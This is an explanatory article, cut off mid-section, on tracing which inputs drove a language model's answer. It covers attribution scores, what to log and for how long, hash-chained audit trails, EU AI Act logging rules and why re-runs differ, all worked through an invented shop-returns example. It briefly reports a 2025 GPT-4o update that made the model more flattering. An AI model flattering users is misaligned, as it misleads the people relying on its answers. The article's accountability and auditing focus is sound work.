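# Which inputs drove a language model's output: feature attribution and logging

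## What it means for an input to have driven an output

Feature attribution methods score each part of a model's input by how much it influenced a particular output. Researchers first developed these methods for classifiers, which take one input and return one label. A language model takes in a lot of text at once and writes its answer piece by piece, so it is harder to tell which text led to which part of the answer. According to Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of course notes on interpretability, attribution identifies which inputs a model used, while other methods address how the model processed them.

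People have practical reasons to ask which input drove an output. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, mentions someone debugging a summary who needs to know whether an invented detail came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words, and a safety researcher who needs to know which part of an input set off a harmful answer. Knowing the source can also matter financially. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, start with Air Canada, which was held liable for its chatbot's misinformation about bereavement fares. They argue that the airline could have checked the answer against its official policy if it had known where the answer came from.

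The running example is a smaller, invented case. A customer asks an online shop's assistant how long she has to return a pair of shoes, and the assistant answers, "You can return them within 30 days." The correct period is 14 days. Before the model answered, the shop's software had fetched three pages from the website and included them in the model's input. Page A is an outdated returns policy that gives 30 days. Page B is an outdated FAQ that repeats page A. Page C covers only shipping. The shop's staff want to know where "30 days" came from.

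### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model then picks one, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random according to those probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again. The input for each new token is therefore the context, which is everything the model received before it began to answer, plus the prefix, which is the part of the answer generated so far.

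The probability of a whole response follows directly. As Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, define it, it is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. With C for the context, the user's question included, and r₁, r₂ and so on for the tokens of a response R:

p(R | C) = p(r₁ | C) × p(r₂ | C, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, r₁, r₂) × …

Products like this shrink quickly. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Analysts therefore work with the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum and is about −21.1 for that answer. A log-probability means little alone, since any particular wording of a long answer is improbable, but differences between log-probabilities are informative. If a change to the input lowers the log-probability of a text by 0.69, the text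 has become half as likely, and a drop of 2.3 makes it a tenth as likely.

An analyst can apply the same arithmetic to part of an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a "statement" as any unbroken run of tokens in the response, and take its probability given the context and the response tokens before it. For the shop, the statement worth explaining is "30 days", and the analyst can leave the polite words around it out of the calculation.

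### What the context contains

A deployed assistant's context contains much more than the conversation a user sees. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, its models' input includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant), every message in the conversation, tool results, images, documents, and definitions of the tools the model may call. Each response becomes part of the input for the next turn, so a mistake in the assistant's second answer is part of the input for its third.

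Some of a model's input never appears on the user's screen. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the system prompt loads first and the user never sees it, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. Anthropic's *Context editing* also describes settings that clear old tool results from the conversation history before the prompt reaches the model, so a document the model read earlier may no longer be in its input.

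To score the context, an analyst first divides it into sources, the units that will each receive a number. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, but a source can be as small as a word or as large as a document. In the returns example the natural sources are the three pages, though the system prompt and the customer's question could have scores as well. (If the system prompt contained the line "our return period is 30 days", nobody would learn this from scoring the pages.)

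### Influence as a comparison

An input drove an output if the output would have been much less likely without it. For a source s, the comparison is

influence of s = log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without s)

Suppose the model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.90 with all three pages in the context. Removing page C leaves the probability at 0.90, so page C had no influence. Removing pages A and B together lowers it to 0.15, which makes the statement six times less likely and reduces its log-probability by 1.79. It is fair to conclude that these two pages drove the statement.

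To apply the definition, the analyst has to choose a threshold for "much" and a procedure for "without". When Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted how many sources mattered to a typical statement, they included a source only if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. The analyst can remove a source by deleting it or by replacing it with a placeholder.

Removing page A alone might hardly change the probability of the statement, because page B still gives 30 days, and removing page B alone might hardly change it either. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes necessary context from sufficient context. A piece of context is necessary if removing it from the full context makes the model's answer wrong, and sufficient if a small selection containing it is enough to recover the right answer. The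 paper defines both by correctness, but the same distinction works for a wrong answer such as "30 days". Each page is then probably sufficient for the statement but not necessary for it. Someone who tested only for necessity, one page at a time, would conclude that neither page drove the statement.

The comparison also concerns probabilities, whereas the shop's customer received a single sample. If the model had given "14" a probability of 0.8 and "30" a probability of 0.2, sampling would still have produced "30" one time in five. Attribution could then show which page raised the probability of "30" to 0.2, but not why "30" was sampled instead of "14", because the input did not determine the random draw.

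### Causing a statement and supporting it

"Attribution" has two meanings in the research literature, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls contributive and corroborative. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce a statement. Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support the statement, whether or not the model relied on them. A source can support a statement by containing the same words, saying the same thing in different words, or logically implying it. None of these tests involves the model, so the same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model had written it. A contributive claim holds only for the model that produced the statement.

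Worledge and colleagues at first applied contributive attribution only to training data, comparing a model with one trained without a given document. They discussed text in the model's context in an appendix. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction between contribution and support to the context. In their example, a model misinterprets something in its context and writes an inaccurate statement. A search for supporting sources may find nothing, because the context doesn't support the statement, but a contributive method should identify the passage that the model misinterpreted.

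Suppose that, in the returns example, page A contained the sentence "refunds arrive within 30 days" and no page mentioned a return period. If the assistant still answered that the customer can return the shoes within 30 days, page A would have caused the statement without supporting it. In other cases, a page supports a sentence that the model would have written without it.

In the original version, pages A and B support "30 days" and, judging by the numbers above, also caused it, but the statement is false. Corroboration shows only that a source supports a statement, and the source can be out of date, so a reviewer who checked the assistant's answer against its retrieved pages would pass it. The citations that many assistants attach to their answers call for similar caution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that developers generally judge these citations by whether the cited text supports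 the claim, so a link to page B is weak evidence that page B affected the answer.

The two kinds of attribution are useful together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that caused it do not also support it. They had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answer 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, then asked it whether each answer was correct. It separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better when they showed it only the highest-scoring sources than when they showed it the whole context.

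When a source is removed, the log-probability of the original text can fall because the model words the same claim differently or because it makes a different claim. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source turns this into "3,475,000 meters", the original text has become less likely but the claim is the same. If the answer becomes "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim has changed. They propose a measure that counts only changes in the claim. Measured by log-probability, a shop assistant that switched from "30 days" to "one month" after losing page A would show a large drop while still telling the customer the same wrong thing.

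### Context, prefix and in-weight knowledge

A statement's content can come from the context, the prefix, or in-weight knowledge, which the model learned in training and can use even if the context doesn't contain it.

The prefix, the text the assistant has written so far, is the easiest input to overlook. When the assistant writes "days", the prefix ends in "within 30", so "days" is close to certain with or without page A. The pages matter earlier, when the assistant writes "30". Nguyen gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The prefix "Le chien est" helps predict "noir", while the English word "black" accounts for its meaning.

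The prefix's share of the influence can grow quickly. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) split the influence on each new token in Qwen3-4B, another small open model, between the original prompt and the text generated since. The two shares were about equal around the 25th token, and by the 30th the generated text accounted for about 55 percent. This result comes from one model and one scoring method, and the crossover could well come at a different point with another model or method. The model wrote the prefix from the context and its weights, so the prefix is not a separate origin. Whatever page A contributed at "30" persists in every later token that depends on "30".

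In-weight knowledge is harder to see because it leaves no text to inspect. A model whose training data included many shops' policies might answer "30 days" without a returns page in its input. In the invented numbers, the 0.15 probability that remained after removing pages A and B comes from in-weight knowledge, provided that the system prompt and the question don't hint at a return period.

An answer's text often doesn't show whether the model read it in the context or recalled it from training, a problem that Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" both when the document in its context supports the answer and when the document is irrelevant. A method that scores the context should, in principle, not attribute a recalled statement to any part of it. But Trinh and colleagues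 point out that a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already had the same information in its weights.

The shop needs to know which case it has because the fixes differ. If pages A and B drove the answer, replacing them should fix it. If the model would have written "30 days" without them, deleting the old pages will not be enough. The staff will have to supply a page or an instruction that gives 14 days, then check that the model follows it.

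### What access each analysis needs

The kind of attribution an analyst can do depends on what the model's provider exposes. Yu and colleagues compare a model's answers as text, then its probabilities over tokens, then its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes to produce those probabilities. These three levels correspond to different kinds of attribution.

| Access | What the analyst can do | In the returns example |
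|---|---|---|
| Text only | Run the model again on a changed context and compare the answers | Count how often "30 days" returns without pages A and B |
| Log-probabilities | Measure how much less likely a given text becomes | Compute the drop for "30 days" |
| Full weights | Also compute gradients and read attention and hidden states | Estimate how sensitive the probability of "30" is to each word of page A |

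The output text alone is enough to detect large effects. If the true probability of "30 days" falls from 0.90 to 0.15, a few dozen runs of each version of the input will show it. A fall from 0.90 to 0.88 would take about 2,000 runs of each version to distinguish from sampling noise, but a single comparison of log-probabilities can show it.

Access to log-probabilities is uneven. OpenAI offers an option that returns them for each token the model has just generated, but the comparison requires the probability of the old answer under a new context. Support for such options can also differ by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a developer reports that a request for log-probabilities fails on gpt-5.4-mini but works on gpt-5.4.

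A model's developer can access its full weights, and anyone with the hardware can do the same for open models. Gradient methods need this access, and so do the classifiers that Brink and colleagues trained on hidden states to tell whether an answer was read from the context or recalled from training. A company that rents its model from a provider will usually have only the text and perhaps some log-probabilities.

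Even full access to the model's weights is of little use without the exact context. If the customer saves the whole chat, she will have her question and the assistant's answer but no record of pages A, B and C.

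## What to log, and how long to keep it

The shop's software assembled the model's input, so the shop, unlike its customer, can save a copy that includes pages A, B and C. It has to save that copy when the model answers. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies of the records that AI agents produce as they run (an agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a payment system). They conclude that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that the system did not record at the time. They also warn that even a detailed log may not be enough, because that depends on what someone later wants to find out.

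The staff want to find out which input drove an output, and the record below would let them start. Its values, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Field | Entry for the returns answer | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Answer 48213, session 9071 | Which record belongs to this complaint? |
| Timestamp | 2 March 2026, 10:32:07 UTC | Which pages, instructions and model were live then? |
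| Model version | shop-model-2026-02-01 | Which model should the staff re-run? |
| System prompt version | 12 | Which other answers ran under the same instructions? |
| Assembled prompt | Full text, 6,140 tokens, with the start and end of each source | What was in the model's input, and where? |
| Retrieved text | Pages A, B and C as they stood, with addresses and search ranks | What did each page contain that morning? |
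| Tool calls and results | One search, "return period shoes"; three pages returned, no errors | How did the pages get into the prompt? |
| Permissions | Read access to all help pages, old ones included | Should the assistant have had access to page A? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, no seed | How random was the choice of words? |
| Output | "You can return them within 30 days.", with token numbers | Which exact text needs explaining? |
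| Log-probabilities | "30": −0.105; "14": −3.2; "days": about 0 | Was "30" the likely choice or an unlucky draw? |
| Reasoning text | None exposed | Did the model write anything about the pages before answering? |

### The input as the model received it

The assembled prompt is the most important field to log, because without it nobody can remove page A and see what changes. Developers sometimes store the parts instead (a template, the customer's message, a list of page addresses) and expect to reassemble them later. This is risky because the code that combines the parts can shorten a long page, reorder the pages or drop old messages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls such code scaffolding and gives the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because it never received all the error messages from the terminal. Someone who had only the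 terminal's own log would think the model had overlooked those messages, but the assembled prompt would show that they were missing.

The best place to copy the prompt is therefore the last point before it reaches the model. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging code built into an agent from interception at its boundary, for instance where it sends a request to an outside service. Interception captures what the software actually sent, but usually without much of the context that built-in code has, such as which text came from page A. An analyst who wants to score the pages needs both the exact text and the boundaries between sources, but Wang and colleagues found few approaches that combine the two ways of logging.

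A shop that rents its model from a provider can log only the input it sent, so any instructions the provider added will be missing from the log. If the shop resends the logged prompt to the same service, the provider will normally add its instructions again, though it may have changed them since.

The log should hold the retrieved pages themselves, not just their addresses. When the complaint arrives, somebody will quickly correct page A to 14 days. A reviewer who opens the logged address a week later will find the correct period and may conclude that the model made up "30 days".

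The search may also have missed a correct returns page. Methods that score the prompt can't score that page, because it wasn't in the prompt. The staff need the search query and the ranking to find out why the outdated page came up instead. They also need any errors, because if the correct page timed out, the tool log may be the only record of it.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers log much more than the call and its result when a tool does more than search. Their list includes the agent's instructions for using the tool, how it gained access, what personal information the tool could draw on, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The same request can return different results when that state differs. They also note that a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the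 agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

Logging the system prompt's version number as well as its full text helps when staff suspect that an instruction caused an error. The full text is enough for examining one answer, but the version number is the quickest way to find all the other answers that the instruction could have affected. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to raise one political topic in unrelated conversations, as Ezell and colleagues recount.

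Permissions show how page A could reach the prompt. If the search tool had access to old help pages that no customer should rely on, the shop can withdraw that access without changing the model. Wang and colleagues found that existing logging approaches commonly record inputs, outputs and running times, while fewer record permissions or reasoning. Software can copy an input as it passes through, but a developer has to link a permission to an action.

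### The model, its settings and its output

Providers often offer a general model name that points to whichever version is newest, so a log entry such as "latest" won't identify the version six months later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became noticeably more flattering. Ezell and colleagues use this incident to show how hard such changes are to diagnose, even for the developer. They propose that developers keep a change log for every version, covering training data, feedback, training methods and scaffolding. The shop can't produce such a log for a model it rents, but it can record the most exact version name the provider offers.

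The sampling settings determine how the software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Temperature controls how random the choice is. At 1, the software draws from the model's own probabilities, and lower values favour the most probable tokens. Top-p restricts the draw to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability, so a value of 1 excludes nothing. A seed, if the provider offers one, fixes the starting point of the random number generator. Identical settings can still give different outputs, as the next section explains. If the staff re-run the prompt at a lower temperature than the original, "30 days" may come back more often than it did for real customers, which would make their counts misleading.

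If anything changes the output before it reaches the customer, such as a filter that removes a sentence or adds a standard notice, the log should include both versions. Attribution requires the text the model generated, but the complaint is about the text the customer read. It also helps to store the token IDs with the text, because the same string can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way, and its probability depends on the split.

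Log-probabilities can show immediately whether a wrong answer was an unlucky draw. In the sample record, the wrong answer, "30", wasn't, because it has a log-probability of −0.105, which is a probability of 0.90, while "14" has −3.2, or about 0.04. The staff have to request these numbers when the model answers, because they may not be able to get them afterwards.

Reasoning text is the text that some models write before their final answer. Ezell and colleagues rate it, the model's responses and the metadata as useful for every type of cause they consider. Reasoning text can help an investigator choose what to test. For example, if the model wrote "the policy page gives 30 days", page A is the obvious input to test first. But, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning text doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. When no reasoning was exposed, some software, such as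 the Watson system in Wang and colleagues' survey, reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. A log should mark reconstructed reasoning as inferred so that later readers don't mistake it for something the model wrote.

Which fields are needed depends on the question. Wang and colleagues propose withholding one kind of record at a time from an analysis, to sort the kinds into essential, conditional and redundant. The staff can do a rough version of this for the shop without running an experiment. They need the assembled prompt, the model version and the output to set up a comparison, but if they lack log-probabilities they can still run the model many times and count the answers. A security team that wanted to know who had edited page A would sort the records differently, starting with timestamps and permissions.

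### Recording the changes around an answer

A record of one answer leaves out the decisions that led to it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a scenario in which a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank later finds unsuitable for the customer's income. A complaint reaches the bank's risk team months after the assistant went live. The team needs to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use at the time, and who had approved them. According to the paper, many organisations have this information scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and emails.

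Their proposed audit trail has three layers: capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of software write an event whenever something relevant happens, such as a training run finishing, a prompt template changing or a manager approving a release. Every event has the same core fields, including the time, the event type, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The store layer keeps these events in a file or database that software can add to but not change. The use layer lets an auditor check the events for tampering, filter them and export a selection. In the returns example, this trail would show who published version 12 of the system prompt and who gave the assistant access to old pages.

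The demonstration software that Ojewale and colleagues built would not log enough for attribution by itself. For each request to a live model, it stores the response time, an optional short preview, and hashes of the request and the response. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one, but nobody can turn a hash back into the text. The shop's staff could use a hash to confirm that a prompt they had found elsewhere was the original, but they couldn't re-run the prompt from the hash alone. The wider design lets events point to a fuller log with stricter access controls, and an attribution analysis depends on that fuller log.

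### How a hash chain exposes later edits

After a complaint, some people may have reasons to change the log. For example, whoever left page A online might want an entry to contain "14 days". A hash chain makes such an edit detectable because each entry stores the hash of the previous one. The demonstration software implements this as follows:

1. The software writes the first entry. There is no earlier hash to store, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in that place.
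2. It computes a hash of the entry's content together with that word, using a standard function called SHA-256, and stores the result with the entry.
3. For each new entry, it copies the hash of the previous one and computes a new hash from the new content and the copied hash together.
4. To check the log, a verifier starts at the first entry, computes every hash again and compares the results with the stored values. It reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch occurred.

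Three entries from the shop's log might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt version 12 goes live | GENESIS | 7c1e… |
| 2 | Assistant answers "30 days" | 7c1e… | a94b… |
| 3 | Staff correct page A | a94b… | 03fd… |

If someone changes entry 2 to "14 days", the verifier computes a new hash, say 5d20…, which doesn't match the stored a94b…. If the person also replaces the stored hash, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still holds a94b… as its previous hash. To hide the edit, the person has to recompute the hash of every later entry too.

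A computer can do that in seconds, so the chain offers little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole file. Cutting off the end is even easier, because a chain without its last ten entries is still valid. The check covers the most recent entries only if someone has kept the latest hash elsewhere, though Ojewale and colleagues describe it as confirming that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. They suggest external timestamping services and cryptographic signatures for stronger protection. More simply, the shop could send the latest hash to an outside accountant every evening.

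The chain also can't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. If the scaffolding logged the wrong version of page A, the wrong version will pass every check. The order of events doesn't establish what caused what either, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. The log can prove that page A was in the prompt before the model answered "30 days", but the staff still have to test whether it affected the answer.

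### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act will require systems that the Act classes as high-risk to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The provider is the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it in its work.

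Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires them to keep.

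These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that fall under EU product-safety law. The Act also has a grace period for some systems that reach the market earlier.

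An assistant that answers questions about returning shoes would probably never be high-risk, so the shop could decide what to log. A similar assistant that ranked job applicants probably would be high-risk, and Article 12 doesn't settle whether its provider would have to log whole prompts.

The wording gives some support to a narrow reading. Article 12 requires the recording of "events" and doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents, sampling settings or model outputs. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which compare people's faces or other features with a database. Their logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Legislators evidently could require input data explicitly when they wanted it, and even here they required only the data behind a match.

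But Article 12 also requires logging to make a system traceable enough for its purpose. If a retrieved document led the hiring assistant to reject qualified applicants, a log of times and request numbers would do little to identify the problem. A provider could reasonably conclude that it must log the full input to make such a system traceable. No enforcement practice settles the question yet, because the article doesn't apply until the end of 2027. The broader reading seems safer for a company that expects to have to explain individual outputs, as long as data protection law allows it to keep the text.

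The condition about control is also open to interpretation. A company that rents a model controls its own application's log but not the records on the provider's servers. It can't assume that the provider will keep a copy for six months.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging events in AI systems, may fill in some of the detail. It sets requirements and a common structure for the logged information. On 10 June 2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* listed it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left, which would have put it out by the end of July. But on 5 September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* still listed it as a final draft. Readers should check ISO's catalogue before citing it as a finished standard.

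A separate European draft is more closely linked to the AI Act. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the draft covers terms, requirements and guidance for logging in any sector, and the European standards bodies opened it for comment on 28 May 2026. They plan to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first obligations apply, so providers who wait for it will have little time to change their software. If the European Commission formally recognises the standard, systems that follow it will count as meeting the matching requirements of the Act.

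### How long to keep it

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and every other component of the system, along with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and location data. Ojewale and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, keeping personal content to a minimum and preferring metadata to raw text. They differ largely because their logs serve different purposes. Ojewale and colleagues want to establish which version was live and who approved it, and metadata is usually enough for this. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to be able to reconstruct an incident, which requires the complete input. Attribution also requires the complete input, so developers have to store it at least for a while if analysts are to do this work.

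Storage space is rarely an obstacle to logging text. A prompt of 6,140 tokens takes up about 25 kilobytes. At 10,000 answers a day, half a year of prompts of that size takes up roughly 45 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Agents that take hundreds of steps or log screenshots need far more space.

Privacy is the harder constraint. The customer asked about shoes, but her record may also contain a foot condition she mentioned, as well as her name, address and order history if a tool fetched them. A large collection of such records is attractive to attackers, and curious employees could read it too. Redacting only the visible conversation leaves much of this information in the log. AgentLeak, a study of multi-agent systems cited by Wang and colleagues, found that private information can pass between agents without appearing in the final output. A log of those internal messages would also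 contain that information.

EU data protection law lets a company keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, so a possible future investigation is a weak reason to keep every prompt indefinitely. The Commission has proposed changes to the data protection rules, but these were still under negotiation as of August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so companies have to plan under the existing law.

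Model providers keep their own copies for limited periods. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider by default stores nothing unless the law requires it. Providers revise these terms, so a company should check its current contract.

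A 30-day retention period would be too short for the returns case. The customer gets her answer on 2 March. She believes she has 30 days to return the shoes, so she sends them back on 30 March. The shop refuses them, and she complains on 7 April. That is 36 days after the answer, so a copy that the provider deleted after 30 days has been gone for six days.

Redacting records lets a company keep them longer, but it can weaken the analysis. Replacing the customer's name with a placeholder will seldom change an answer about return periods, but removing her order date might, if the model used it to work out a deadline. A redacted prompt is a different input from the one the model received, so anyone who re-runs it should check that it still produces "30 days" before drawing conclusions.

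The shop can delete prompts without changing the log if it keeps them in a separate store and puts only a hash of each one in the chain. Deleting a prompt then doesn't break any link. However, a short message such as "Can I return my shoes?" is easy to guess, and anyone who guesses it can check by computing its hash and comparing it with the one in the chain. The software should therefore add a long random value to each prompt before hashing, store that value with the prompt, and delete the two together.

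Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest starting with a longer period where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. For the returns assistant, keeping full prompts for 90 days would be more than long enough to cover a complaint like this one. After that, the shop could delete the text and keep the version numbers, timestamps and hashes. A small group of staff would have access to the full prompts, and the software would log each time they opened a record. When the complaint arrives on 7 April, they copy record 48213 to a separate file so that the scheduled deletion doesn't remove it during the investigation.

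## Re-running a logged output

Once the staff have saved record 48213, they can send the same prompt to the same model again. They may get a different answer, because the original request ran at temperature 1 and each request is a new random draw. Temperature zero (greedy decoding) should remove the randomness, but in practice the text can still change between runs.

### Why the text changes at temperature zero

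Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then rounds 1008 to 1010. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025).

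A language model's output can change on a re-run because servers process requests together in batches, and the batch size varies. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a sum across several cores and then adds up the partial results. The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see or control. Outputs are often said to change because GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation mistaken for language models. When the company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed doesn't help because it controls only the random draws.

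A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the other requests in the batch can also affect which sub-networks process a token.

Rounding differences are tiny. At temperature zero they change the text only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). In the returns record, "30" has a probability of 0.90 and "14" about 0.04, so rounding is very unlikely to reverse their order.

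A long answer contains many more chances for a near-tie. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which are small GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The test covered only one prompt and one model, but it is strong evidence that varying batch sizes caused the differences, because changing the kernels removed them all.

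In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference they diverged almost immediately, because each later token depends on the changed one. A one-sentence answer about returns is therefore much less likely to change when re-run than a long report.

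### Deterministic serving in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, both offer a mode based on batch-invariant kernels. Users have to switch it on. In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as a beta version, whereas LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) had already claimed "fully deterministic inference" for SGLang a year earlier.

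In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes on two small open models. They compared logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities, and counted a match only if every bit agreed. For the batch test, they ran the same prompts alone and in batches of different sizes. For the re-scoring test, they generated a response one token at a time, then fed the prompt and the response so far into a separate copy of the software. The table gives the share of comparisons that matched. FA3 and Triton are two options for computing attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens.

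| Software and mode | Attention | Llama3.1-8B: batch | Llama3.1-8B: re-scoring | Gemma3-4B: batch | Gemma3-4B: re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FA3 | 60% | 14% | 24% | 1% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FA3 | 100% | 100% | 65% | 1% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 100% | 100% | 82% | 50% |
| SGLang, default | FA3 | 53% | 15% | 27% | 1% |
| SGLang, deterministic | FA3 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 1% |
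| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 100% | 1% | 86% | 1% |

The modes mostly worked for Llama and failed for Gemma. vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3, so an analyst should check the list for the exact model or repeat the test. Vosti, a competing program from Qin and colleagues, passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models. It runs only on a single GPU, and its guarantee doesn't cover a change of hardware or compiler.

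Determinism also makes a server slower. In a Thinking Machines Lab test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and 42 seconds with the company's best deterministic version. Gond and colleagues found that one request for deterministic output slowed the ten others in its batch, cutting total output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates text at normal speed. For requests that need determinism, such as audits, it then recomputes the text in fixed-size blocks and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference.

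Attribution seldom needs a re-run to match the original bit for bit. A mismatch in the last digit matters little when the staff are measuring a drop of 1.79 in log-probability. They can score the unchanged prompt several times to see how much the output's log-probability varies, and trust only drops well above that variation.

### Re-scoring and regenerating

An analyst can use the logged prompt in two ways. To re-score the logged answer, she gives the model both the prompt and the answer, and reads off the probability of each token in the answer without generating new text. To regenerate, she gives the model only the prompt and lets it write another answer.

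Re-scoring measures how much less likely the logged words become when part of the input is removed. It involves no random sampling, so one pass for each version of the prompt is usually enough. Regenerating the output shows what customers would have seen instead, and how often.

Re-scoring and regenerating can give different numbers for the same change, because re-scoring keeps the logged prefix. Without pages A and B, "30 days" has a probability of 0.15 after the words "You can return them within". But a model with no returns policy in its input might begin with "I couldn't find our return period". If only half of new answers began with the logged opening and the rest never mentioned 30 days, "30 days" would appear in about 7.5 percent of new answers, although re-scoring would still give 15 percent. Re-scoring, where possible, is therefore the better way to explain the logged sentence, while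 regenerating is the better way to test whether deleting the pages will fix the assistant.

Regenerated answers should use the logged temperature. If removing a page lowered the probability of "30" from 0.90 to 0.55, "30" would still be the most probable token, so runs at temperature zero would show no change.

### Twenty runs with the pages and twenty without

The staff regenerate the answer 20 times with the original prompt and 20 times without pages A and B. They decide beforehand which answers count as "30 days", including whether "one month" does. They alternate between the two prompts, so that a change in the service halfway through affects both.

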